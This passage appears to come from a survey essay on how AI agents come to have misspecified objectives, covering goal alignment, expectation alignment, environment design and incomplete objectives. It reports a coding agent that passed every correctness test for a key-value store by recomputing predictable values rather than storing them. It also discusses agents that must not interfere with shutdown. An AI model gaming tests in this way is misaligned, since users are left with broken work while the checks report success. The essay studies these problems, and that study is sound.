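where $V$ measures how certain the agent would be, after that answer, about whether it can achieve the true goal. Calculating $V$ exactly would mean testing every possible combination of wishes, so the algorithm uses a cheaper lower bound. It sets $V$ to 1 if the user says yes to something impossible, because the true goal is then certainly out of reach. In other cases it multiplies together the probabilities that the user wants each of the impossible fluents still in doubt.

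In the kitchen, using the ladder is the only thing the agent cannot do. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the user wants the agent to use it. If the user answers yes to the ladder question, the task is impossible, and if the user answers no, the only obstacle is gone, so the question scores 1. A question about the leaves or the water scores 0.5 because the agent still wouldn't know whether the user wants it to use the ladder. The agent should therefore ask about the ladder first.

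The agent stops asking as soon as one of three things happens:

- The user wants something the agent cannot achieve.
- The agent can achieve each confirmed wish separately but not all of them together with the stated goal.
- The agent finds a plan that covers the stated goal, all the confirmed wishes and everything it has not yet asked about.

If the user does not care about the ladder, the agent can stop asking after that answer and make tea with the good leaves. At worst it asks about every fluent in $S$, so if the user answers correctly, it finds a suitable plan whenever one exists.

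Mechergui and Sreedharan ran the algorithm on the tea example ten times. It asked 4.2 questions on average and as many as eight. The ladder was the only obstacle, so the process ended once the algorithm asked about it, which was at about the fourth question on average. The published scoring rule seems to have the algorithm ask that question first, and Mechergui and Sreedharan do not explain the difference.

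### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in this class, and computer scientists believe no method can solve all its cases quickly.

The proof starts from the known result that deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Any such problem can be turned into a goal alignment problem by giving the agent the same actions, initial state and goal, and making that goal the user's true goal as well. The user believes in a magic action that needs no preconditions and achieves the whole goal at once, and plans to perform it. Even if the agent can ask about every fluent, it can satisfy this user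 if and only if the original planning problem has a solution, so any method that solves goal alignment also solves planning.

Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as a sign that a hard computational problem remains even after they remove the usual complications. They are right, but that problem is planning. The proof doesn't penalize the agent for asking questions, yet answers about the goal don't make the plan any easier to find. An agent with a perfectly specified goal would face the same difficulty. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much work a user's false beliefs add.

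### Twenty-five planning problems

The tests used five planning-competition problems from each of five domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Driverlog and Logistics (moving goods), Elevators (carrying passengers), and Rover (exploring a planet). Mechergui and Sreedharan used the competition goal as the true goal and randomly deleted one part of it to get the stated goal. To create the user's false beliefs, they randomly deleted preconditions and negative effects from the description of the agent's actions. They ran each problem ten times and compared the number of questions the agent asked with the number of fluents it could have asked about.

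| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average asked, out of all possible, in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6 of 3; 3.8 of 4; 5.9 of 7; 6.4 of 7; 7.3 of 8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 of 24; 14 of 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8 of 12; 10.3 of 12; 10.8 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

The strongest result is that the agent did not need to ask any questions in 13 of the 25 problems. This result comes entirely from the upper bound. In those problems the agent could bring about everything the user expected, so it never had to guess which parts the user cared about.

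The ranking of questions matters only in the other 12 problems, where it performed much worse. Those problems had 192 possible questions in total, and the agent asked 121 of them on average, or 63%. The Rover problem took about 29 questions, more than most people would be willing to answer. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe Blocksworld as the exception and suggest that the method works best when there are many fluents. But the method also saved very few questions on three of the Logistics problems. Those had 12 possible questions each, while the two that needed no questions had 13, so size cannot fully explain the difference.

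The way the false beliefs were created may have played a part. If the simulated user's model lacks one of an action's negative effects, the user might think a block is still on the table after the agent has stacked it on another block. The final state the user expects is then impossible, and the agent has to work through the contradictions by asking questions. This would be more common in Blocksworld because it has few facts and many of them exclude one another.

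Computing time was not a problem. The slowest case took about 35 seconds and most took less than six.

### What the simulated users could not get wrong

Deleting preconditions makes actions look easier than they are, and deleting negative effects makes them look less disruptive. So every simulated user erred only by overestimating the agent. Real users also underestimate agents, for example by thinking that an agent cannot climb when it can.

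A more serious limitation is that the missing part of the goal was unrelated to the user's false beliefs, because Mechergui and Sreedharan created the two through separate random deletions. The tests therefore do not show that being wrong about the agent makes users leave things out. They do show that an agent can recover a missing part of the goal from a user who is wrong about the agent, which is useful and which Mechergui and Sreedharan say no earlier method could do.

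The agent also had a perfect copy of the user's model. Without that copy, there is no upper bound and no way to measure detours. Researchers in human-aware AI have long known that the assumption is unrealistic. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an agent would have to learn the user's model, but they assumed it was available so they could concentrate on explanations. In their later map experiments, they knew what participants believed because they had given them the wrong map. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed 46 papers from four AI conferences and found a clear lack of work on what users believe about agents.

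Their review also covers the model of human decisions behind the detour formula, which assumes that people usually choose efficient plans and make random errors. This model is the most widely used in the papers they reviewed, and they describe it as "known to be insufficient in many cases". A user might fetch the ladder out of habit, or because they forgot about the leaves in the lower cupboard, but the formula would treat either action as evidence of what the user wants.

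In the goal alignment tests, a program stood in for the user and always answered correctly. The tests also didn't require anyone to write out a full plan, which would be demanding for a real user. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that the plan could instead describe how the user would do the task themselves. The agent would then need a model of the user's own abilities, but watching someone make tea is easier than getting them to write instructions. Sreedharan adds that the method deals only with asymmetry in knowledge. It assumes that user and agent describe the world with the same fluents, and an agent without a fluent for tea leaf quality would not ask about it.

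### From a possible cause to a common one

If a problem persists after a proposed cause is removed, that cause is not necessary. This argument applies to false beliefs as well as to reward functions. A tea drinker who understands the agent perfectly, including the ladder, can still forget to mention the leaves. False beliefs are therefore not necessary either, and the argument cannot rank the two causes.

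Mechergui and Sreedharan could reply that a user who forgets the leaves has also failed to foresee what the agent would do. So has anyone who is surprised by a result, including a designer who chose the wrong number for a reward. If the claim that users misjudge agents is taken that broadly, it covers every cause of misspecification and is no longer an alternative to any of them. The narrower claim is that people leave things out because they are wrong about what the agent can do or how it will choose. This claim could be false, and testing it requires evidence from real users.

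Some evidence supports the first half of this view, that people write for the agent they imagine. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to write two specifications for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague an overall aim and room to explore, but gave the AI system rigid, detailed instructions because they expected it to follow requests literally and miss the intent. One participant, who assumed that an AI system would "just steamroll right ahead", gave it everything in the human version plus orders to report daily, ask when uncertain and never make assumptions.

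These users changed their specifications because of what they believed about the agent, as the theory predicts. But if they misjudged the agent, they expected too little of it, unlike the tea drinker. They wrote more as a result, which probably protected them from some omissions. However, an agent that follows needlessly detailed steps may miss a better way to reach the goal. Petridis and colleagues had participants write the specifications without running them, so the study cannot show whether their beliefs were accurate or whether the extra instructions would have helped. Early adopters have also had more chances than most people to learn what an agent gets wrong. Someone using an agent for the first time may be much more like the tea drinker, who trusted it with the ladder.

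## When no reward function is right in both the user's and the agent's model

A user who is wrong about an agent can sometimes still give it a good objective, as the tea drinker could have done by asking for good leaves. But Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Expectation Alignment* that this is sometimes impossible with reward functions, because every reward function that would make the agent behave well looks wrong to the user. If they are correct, it is a mistake in those situations to try to recover the user's "true" reward function and give it to the agent.

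### From expectations to rewards

The theory treats a reward function as a means to an end. The user starts with expectations about which states the agent should visit or avoid, then chooses a reward function they believe will produce that behaviour.

To state expectations exactly, the theory uses occupancy frequency, which is how much time the agent spends in a state under a given policy, with later steps counting less. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$ it is

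$$x^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,[s_t = s]\Big]$$

where $[s_t = s]$ is 1 if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, reaches its charging dock one step later and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the hall has an occupancy of 1 and the dock has $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. Dividing by the total of 10 turns these into shares of 0.1 and 0.9. If each state has a fixed reward, the policy's total reward is each state's occupancy (before the division) times its reward, added up over all the states.

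An expectation set is a list of conditions on these shares. Each condition $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k\rangle$ consists of a group of states $S_e$, a comparison $\mathcal{O}$ such as "more than" or "equal to", and a number $k$ between 0 and 1. "Never enter the nursery" becomes $\langle\{\text{nursery}\}, =, 0\rangle$, and "get to the dock at some point" becomes $\langle\{\text{dock}\}, >, 0\rangle$. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume people keep such lists in their heads. They also explain that users would not simply hand the list over, because it can be much longer than a reward function and because users may leave out states they wrongly think the agent can't reach, such as the top of a table.

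A reward function is sufficient to the user if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose under it would meet every expectation in the user's model. A sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks an expectation in that model. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets every expectation in the agent's model, regardless of its reward under the written function. The agent's task is to find an expectation-aligned policy or recognise that none exists.

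These definitions describe mistaken beliefs about agents well, but they leave out designers who understand the agent and cannot express what they want in the notation. Such designers never have a reward function they consider sufficient, so the definition of misspecification does not apply to them.

### Two switches

The central example has three states: a start state, where the agent faces two switches, and two end states, one safe and one unsafe, where it can no longer act. The right switch leads to the safe state and the left switch to the unsafe one. The user wants the agent to reach the safe state but believes the switches work the other way round.

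Suppose a reward can attach only to pressing a switch. This is the strict reading of the example, because Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards on state-action pairs, and the end states have no actions. The user awards 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. In the user's model, pressing left earns 1 and leads to the safe state. In the agent's model, pressing left also earns 1, since the reward does not depend on where the switch leads, so the agent presses left and ends up in the unsafe state.

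Choosing different reward values does not help. Let the rewards for left and right be $a$ and $b$. The user will reject any reward function with $b > a$, because they would expect the agent to press right and come to harm. If $a > b$, the agent presses left. If $a = b$, pressing left is still one of its optimal policies, which is enough to make the reward misspecified. Every reward function the user would accept therefore allows the unsafe outcome.

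This example proves their first theorem, that for some combinations of user's model, agent's model and expectation set, no reward function is both sufficient in the user's model and correctly specified for the agent. They conclude that talking about a true reward function no longer makes sense. In their view, the theorem also rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward function that fits both the designer's intended environment and the real one.

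### Rewarding the outcome

The theorem is correct, but the example depends heavily on what the user can reward. Suppose the user can instead award 1 for arriving in the safe state. Arrival comes one step after the press, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward has a discounted value of 0.9.

| Reward function | Left and right in the user's model | Left and right in the agent's model | What the agent does |
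|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing left | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Presses left, unsafe |
| 1 for arriving in the safe state | 0.9 and 0 | 0 and 0.9 | Presses right, safe |

The user considers the second reward function sufficient, and it is correct for the agent. The user is still wrong about the switches and is surprised when the agent presses the right-hand one, but the agent ends up where the user wanted it.

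Research on reward learning supports the idea that rewards for outcomes carry over to a changed environment better than rewards for actions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) studied agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour in one environment and then use it in another where actions have different effects. They proved that if the expert's real reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, then under a mild condition on the first environment, the two rewards lead to the same optimal policy in every environment. Conversely, they proved that a learned reward can carry over to every environment only if it depends on the state alone, since a reward for actions can encode the effects those actions had in the first environment.

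They tested this by training a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disabling and shrinking its two front legs. With a learned reward that depended only on the state, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for an ant trained on the real reward. The rival methods did not get the disabled ant to move forwards. In a maze where the researchers moved a wall, again only the state-based reward reliably got the agent to its goal.

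However, rewarding states does not always solve the problem. In an invented example, a user wants a cleaning agent to visit both the kitchen and the bedroom. The user believes that the hall leads to the kitchen, and that a one-way door leads from the kitchen to the bedroom. In reality, the hall leads to the bedroom, and the one-way door leads from the bedroom to the kitchen. The agent can stay in either room indefinitely. The user gives a reward of 1 for each step in the kitchen and 2 for each step in the bedroom. In the user's model, going through to the bedroom earns 17.1 and staying in the kitchen earns 9, so the agent should visit both rooms. In the agent's model, staying in the bedroom earns 18 and moving on to the kitchen earns 9.9, so the agent never reaches the kitchen.

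No other pair of numbers works in both models, because the bedroom must be worth at least as much as the kitchen in the user's model and less than the kitchen in the agent's. The conflict disappears if the state also records which rooms the agent has visited, because the user can then reward having visited both. The same addition makes a Markov reward possible for the button task, which Abel and colleagues showed has none otherwise.

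So a user with false beliefs about an agent may well have a true reward function, and in the switch example it is the obvious one. But the user cannot identify it by checking, because both reward functions in the table look right to them and only one is safe. This is a danger in practice because people reward actions as well as outcomes. In reward shaping, for instance, each reward for an intermediate step depends on a belief about what that step does. The objection does not undermine Mechergui and Sreedharan's proposal to give the agent expectations instead of a reward function, because "reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one" means the same thing in both models.

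### Working back from a reward to the expectations behind it

The agent does not receive the expectation set, so it has to infer one from the reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for a simple case in which every expectation is to visit or avoid a state, the agent knows the user's model, and the user expects the agent to follow an optimal policy.

The reward values alone aren't enough to identify which states the user wants the agent to visit or avoid. A high value may only mark a step on the way to a goal, and users may give no value to states that they think the agent is certain to reach or certain to miss. The algorithm instead looks at which policies the reward function makes optimal in the user's model. It assumes the user would have rejected the reward function if any of those policies went against their wishes. The states the user may want avoided are therefore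 those that no optimal policy visits, and the states they may want visited are those that every optimal policy visits.

Linear programs can build both lists. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves large ones quickly. The variables here are occupancy frequencies $x(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. They describe a possible policy if they satisfy, for every state $s$,

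$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)$$

The left side is the time the agent spends in $s$. On the right, $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other, and the sum is the discounted flow into $s$ from all states, where $T$ gives the probability of each transition. A further constraint fixes the total reward at the best achievable value, so only optimal policies remain. To test whether the user may want a state avoided, the program finds the most time any optimal policy can spend there. If the maximum is zero, the state goes on the avoid list. To test whether the user may want it visited, a second program checks whether any optimal policy never goes there. If none exists, the state goes on the visit list.

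The agent then switches to its own model and looks for a policy that visits everything on one list and avoids everything on the other. Often there is no such policy, so each state $i$ gets a variable $d_i \ge 0$ that measures how far the policy falls short:

$$\sum_a x(s_i,a) = d_i \ \text{ (avoid)} \qquad\qquad \sum_a x(s_j,a) + d_j \ge \epsilon \ \text{ (visit)}$$

The program minimizes the sum of the $d$'s. It needs a small positive $\epsilon$ where the published version has 0, because every policy meets the condition with 0. If all the $d$'s are zero, the agent has its policy and asks nothing. Otherwise, it asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about states whose $d$ is positive. A yes makes the state's condition compulsory and a no removes it. The agent then solves the program again, and repeats this until it finds a policy, proves that none exists or has no states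 left to ask about.

In a made-up house, an agent can get from the hall to its dock through the kitchen or through the study, where a stiff door often takes several tries to open. The user rewards time at the dock and believes both routes are open. In the user's model, every optimal policy goes through the kitchen, so the visit list contains the hall, the kitchen and the dock, and the avoid list contains the study. But the kitchen door is locked, so the agent can't satisfy both lists. It asks whether it must visit the kitchen and whether it must avoid the study. If the user says no to both, it goes through the study. If somebody is asleep in the study and the user says the agent must stay out, it can report that it can't reach the dock.

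The avoid list also covers requirements that the user never thought of. No optimal policy in the user's model puts the agent on top of the table, so the table goes on the list even though nobody mentioned it. But the list also includes every harmless place off the best route. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which users leave intermediate goals unstated because their model of the task differs from the agent's.

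### Five kinds of grid

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld, each in four sizes with five random layouts. The simulated user had a slightly wrong model of the grid and wanted the agent to reach one goal square and avoid some others.

| Domain | What the user gets wrong | Questions on the smallest and largest grids | Expectations broken by the baseline on the same grids |
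|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Unaware of a movable walkway | 2.2 and 14.3 | 1.6 and 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Obstacles | 2.4 and 11.8 | 1.4 and 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | Which doors the agent may use | 1.4 and 4.4 | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where each type of terrain is | 3.0 and 2.4 | 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.7 and 7.5 | 1.0 and 1.4 |

These figures are averages. The agent asked few questions compared with the number of squares. On the largest Walkway grid, which has 121 squares, it asked about 14. The slowest problems took just under four minutes. A method from research on side effects, which chooses questions to limit the worst-case loss, solved no problems within 30 minutes. The researchers had given it no information about which features of the world the agent could safely change, and it spent its time calculating candidate policies, whose number grows exponentially.

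The baseline in the last column was a modified form of inverse reward design that skipped the method's inference step, in which the agent works out how probable each candidate reward function is. Instead, it gave a high reward to every square on the visit list and a negative reward to every square on the avoid list, then maximised the total. It also couldn't ask questions. The expectations it broke are a good argument for checking both lists before acting on them, but weak evidence against inverse reward design.

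Mechergui and Sreedharan list no broken expectations for their own algorithm because it guarantees none. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has an exact copy of the user's model and the user expects optimal behaviour and answers truthfully. The simulation met all three conditions. For users who expect the agent to make mistakes, they outline a version that considers every policy the user thinks reasonably likely. A state that one of these policies visits and another avoids goes on both lists, so the agent may have more to ask about.

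The tests also did not include the theorem's situation, in which no reward function is correct in both models. Rewards in these grids depended only on the square, and the user had a single goal. A reward of 1 at the goal and a large enough penalty on each forbidden square would have been correct in both models if the user's expectations were achievable in both. The algorithm may still be useful in such grids, since a user with a wrong map may not write that reward function. But the results don't show how often real users face the theorem's situation.

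### Correcting the user's model

An agent could also correct the user's beliefs behind the objective instead of changing the objective itself, using model reconciliation, which human-aware AI researchers developed for explaining plans. The user could then write a better reward function without help. Chakraborti and colleagues compared the smallest set of corrections that explains a plan with other kinds of explanation. A list of every difference between the user's model and the agent's is easy to compute but can be very long. The smallest explanation is easier to understand, but a later correction can invalidate it by making another plan look better. A stricter kind of explanation remains valid whatever else the user learns, but it requires more detail.

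In the two-switch example, giving the smallest explanation doesn't help repair a bad objective, because the agent explains itself only when the objective is already good. If the user rewards pressing left, the agent plans to press left. That is also the best plan in the user's model, so the smallest explanation is to say nothing, and the agent proceeds to the unsafe state. If the user instead rewards arriving in the safe state, the agent presses right, which alarms the user, and the agent explains that the right switch leads to safety.

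The method was designed to justify plans that look odd, but a misspecified objective can produce a plan that looks normal. To repair objectives, an agent would have to compare the plan's outcomes in the two models and tell the user when they differ, even if the same plan is best in both. With two switches, the agent could instead list every difference between the models, but few users would read the full list for a house.

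*On Model Reconciliation* (2022) uses conversation to let the agent learn what the user believes, rather than assuming the agent already knows. In each round, the agent explains its plan, the user responds, and the agent updates its beliefs about the user's model. The method still assumes that the user's model approximates the agent's and that both can be written as logic programs.

### Changing the surroundings

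Someone could instead swap the wires behind the two switches, which would make the user's belief true and the reward for pressing left correct without anyone rewriting it. Companies already adapt buildings to agents. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes how Amazon helped its warehouse robots by improving the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and turning the air conditioning units to blow sideways.

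*Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) uses changes to the environment to bring the result of an agent's work closer to what the user expected. In its example, a user asks an agent to water plants that stand under heat lamps in a greenhouse, expecting it to use a watering can. The user does not know that the agent can use a hose. The agent sprays the lamps with the hose, and they shatter and set the greenhouse on fire.

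Goal state divergence is the set of facts that differ between the final state the user expected and the one the agent brings about. In the notation of classical planning, with $T(\pi, I, D)$ for the state that plan $\pi$ leads to, it is

$$T(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)\ \triangle\ T(\pi^R, I^R, D^R)$$

where $H$ marks the user's plan and model, $R$ marks the agent's, and $\triangle$ picks out the facts that are true in one state but not in the other. The size of the divergence is the number of such facts. Since several plans can achieve the same goal, a designer may not know which one the user has in mind or which one the agent will choose. The researchers therefore calculate a lower bound, the smallest divergence over all pairs of plans, and an upper bound, the largest.

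Four facts describe a simplified greenhouse: the plants are watered, the can is beside the plants, the hose is uncoiled and the lamps are wet. The user expects only the first two to be true at the end. If the agent uses the can, it produces exactly that state, so the divergence is 0. If it uses the hose, the can stays on its shelf, the hose is left uncoiled and the lamps get wet, so the divergence is 3. If it uses both, the divergence is 2.

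| Change to the greenhouse | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Put the can closer to the agent | 0 | 3 |
| Cover the lamps | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the hose | 0 | 0 |

Moving the can makes the agent much more likely to use it, but the upper bound stays at 3 because the agent could still fetch the hose. The bound covers every possible plan, even one in which the agent walks in ten circles before watering anything. A designer who insists on an upper bound of zero will therefore sometimes remove a useful tool when moving it would have been enough. The measure also counts all facts equally. Covering the lamps prevents the fire but lowers the bound by only one, as much as coiling the hose would.

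The method looks for the smallest set of changes that brings both bounds under chosen limits. It calculates each bound by solving an ordinary planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for the user's model and one for the agent's. A planner completes the task in the user's model, then in the agent's, and then compares the copies one fact at a time. If each disagreement carries a very large penalty, the plan with the lowest total penalty gives the lower bound. If each agreement carries the penalty instead, the lowest-penalty plan gives the upper bound. The search tries single changes first, then pairs, and so on, looking for a set that brings the lower bound to zero. It then checks the upper bound.

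In a master's thesis with the same title, Sikes (2025) reports tests on 25 planning-competition problems, five from each of five domains, with five versions of each. To create the user's false beliefs, Sikes deleted five random facts from the user's version of the starting state. The method brought both bounds to zero in all five domains. Average times per problem ranged from 4 seconds to about two minutes. Trying every possible set of changes usually took four to five times as long, but only about 1.5 times as long in the Logistics domain.

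These tests measured speed more than protection. A repair always existed, because five changes could undo the five deletions. Some permitted changes altered the user's version of the starting state, which in practice would mean telling the user something and leaving the building as it was. Sikes had also rewritten the goals so that all plans would end in the same state, to make an upper bound of zero possible. In the greenhouse, this would be like asking the agent to water the plants, put the can beside them, leave the hose coiled and keep the lamps dry, and a user who specified all that would have little need for the method.

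The approach suits warehouses and greenhouses better than homes, because the designer has to know the users' beliefs in advance and be free to rearrange the place. The designer also has to choose the right facts to describe each state. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan point out in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) that extra facts can record what happened along the way, so that the final state shows whether the agent passed through a dangerous state. But if the designer didn't think to include a fact about wet lamps, spraying them doesn't increase the divergence.

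## The view that no objective can be complete

According to the view that no objective can be complete, people care about far more things than they could ever write down. Better notation or a more accurate picture of the agent would therefore not stop them from leaving things out. For example, someone who understands a greenhouse and its watering agent perfectly can still forget to say that the heat lamps must stay dry.

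Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make this argument about software written by AI agents. One agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not save the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated them and recomputed them on request. The specification did not say that the program had to save the values it was given. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not.

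That requirement was too obvious to state. Users leave out other requirements because they think nothing could violate them. A visitor who believes that every route to a museum crosses the river won't ask to see the river on the way. Still other requirements are missing because nobody foresees the cases they would cover. In another of Krentsel's examples, a company's agent processes its first four-figure refund before the company realises that large refunds need human approval.

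A reminder would have been enough for the store's developers. The visitor needs a better map, so the visitor's omission also fits the view that users misjudge agents. Neither a reminder nor a better map would have helped the company, because it had no refund rule in mind to state.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions in closed domains. The full requirement for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers $x$ and $y$ is to output $(x + y) \bmod 256$, and a proof can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But this requirement applies only to the arithmetic. Anyone who also cares about the circuit's power consumption or its behaviour in the heat has to add more requirements, and those may have gaps.

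### The visitor who doesn't know about the metro

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* deals with requirements that seem to the user impossible to violate. For example, a tourist who doesn't know the city has a metro asks for a plan to get to the art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre on the way, and may want to do both. The agent's plan uses the metro and skips both.

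In the tourist's model, crossing the river is a bottleneck state, meaning that every possible route to the goal passes through it. Users have no reason to ask for a bottleneck, because they think the agent can't avoid it. The method therefore assumes that any unstated subgoals are among the bottlenecks in the user's model.

The agent doesn't know that model, but it has a set of models the user might hold. The set can be infinite, since the probabilities in the models can take any value. But whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, so the agent has a finite number of cases to check. To test a state, it solves a planning problem with a small reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for passing through that state. If the best policy has a positive value, the goal can be reached without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

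The agent then looks for a policy that visits every bottleneck it has found on the way to the goal. If one exists, the agent asks nothing. Otherwise it chooses questions to minimize the expected number it will have to ask, treating yes and no as equally likely answers. The researchers proved that it should first ask about the bottlenecks it can't reach at all.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the tourist might want to cross the bridge, see the old town and walk along the river. The bridge is closed, and the agent can include either the old town or the riverside but not both. It asks about the bridge first. If the tourist insists on it, no route will do and the agent stops. If not, it asks about the old town. A no ends the questions, because the riverside route then covers everything the tourist might still want. Only after a yes does it have to ask about the riverside. The expected number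 of questions is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = 1.75$$

Starting with the old town would take 2.25 on average, and asking about everything would take 3.

The researchers compared this strategy with asking about every bottleneck in four kinds of gridworld. On 4-by-4 grids, it took an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions instead of 3.7 to 4.8, a reduction of 22% to 41%. On 8-by-8 grids, it took about 3 questions instead of about 12 in three of the four kinds. The fourth kind, four rooms joined by doorways, had so few bottlenecks that asking about all of them also took about 3 questions. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the largest grids needed more than five minutes of computing.

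A program again played the user and always answered correctly. The method doesn't require people to list their unstated subgoals, an approach that Mechergui and Sreedharan's work on goal alignment had already ruled out. It relies on people recognising a subgoal when the agent names it. That is plausible for a river, but a tourist who had never thought about the river might say yes just because it sounds pleasant. The researchers left user studies for later.

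Bottlenecks also miss some things that are too obvious to state. The tourist surely doesn't want to walk along a motorway, but knows that such a route exists, so staying off the motorway is not a bottleneck. Besides, the method looks only for places to visit, not places to avoid.

### Contracts between people have gaps too

Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because thinking of every case takes a lot of work, people make drafting mistakes, and some terms are hard to enforce, but most still work well enough.

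Common sense, social norms and the law supply terms that a contract leaves out. Suppose a homeowner hires a decorator to paint the living room white by Friday. The contract doesn't mention the carpet, but the decorator covers it, because decorators know that people don't like paint on their carpets and they want the neighbours to hire them too. If the decorator ruined the carpet, a court would probably hold that the contract implied reasonable care.

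An agent that maximises a reward function has none of this unless somebody builds it in. If its reward depends only on white walls and the date, putting down dust sheets earns no reward and delays the painting. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the comparison to language models, with the developer or user as the employer, the model as the contractor, and an action together with its reward as the contract. No developer can set the right reward for every possible answer. Even a term like "no harmful bias" is incomplete, because what counts as harmful depends on the context.

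Stanczak and colleagues propose that developers fill the gaps in an objective as societies do, with norms, economic mechanisms and legal principles. For instance, where alcohol is forbidden, a model that suggests evening activities should not recommend a bar. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave the technical methods to later research, so their paper is more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it.

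Courts and norms don't always restrain people either. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, point out that a company maximising profit under explicit laws will tend to end up exactly at the edge of what is legal. Small gaps in the law can then cause a lot of harm. The decorator's contract works partly because decorators don't search for the cheapest way to satisfy its wording.

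### What happens when an agent optimises an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something out of an objective is certain to do serious damage. In their model, the user values $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, the agent can improve one attribute only by letting another decline. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent maximizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

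Suppose a video site has 16 units of its viewers' attention to divide between videos that bring in advertising revenue and videos that are good for the viewers. The scores for the two attributes, revenue ($r$) and well-being ($w$), are the base-2 logarithms of the units each receives, so every extra point takes twice as much attention as the last. The constraint is $2^r + 2^w \le 16$. The owner values $r + w$, but the agent's objective includes only $r$.

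| Units for revenue | Units for well-being | Revenue score | Well-being score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.58 | 2 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
| 15.98 | 0.02 (1/64) | 4.00 | −6 | −2.00 |

The agent helps at first because revenue starts with too little attention. After the second row, the loss in well-being outweighs each gain in revenue. Between the last two rows, revenue rises by less than 0.1 while well-being falls by 6, and the loss grows without limit as the remaining attention shrinks towards zero.

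Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any fixed objective that omits an attribute, however the agent optimises it, if two conditions hold. The first is that for every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact, or closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The video site meets this condition, but it would not if each extra point of revenue always lowered well-being by exactly one point, because the agent could then keep trading one for the other without changing the total.

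The second condition is that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If a rule reserved four units for well-being, the agent would have to stop at the third row, and the owner would still be better off than at the start. When both conditions hold, the agent eventually pushes the owner's value below any chosen level $u$. The first condition is also necessary, because without it at least one incomplete objective does not lead to this result.

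Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair as the objective, and in every case the designer eventually became worse off than at the start.

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain it makes is real. On the video site, though, all the attention is already in use, so the agent could do nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make an agent preserve a large and unknown set of things.

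Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. The owner could reward revenue while it has little attention and switch the agent off at eight units. The proof assumes that the agent wastes nothing, so well-being falls only when that raises revenue. If the agent may waste resources, a tiny gain in revenue could come with an enormous loss elsewhere, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off at once. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the owner to react, and it mustn't interfere when the owner steps in. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state but requires the assumptions of both.

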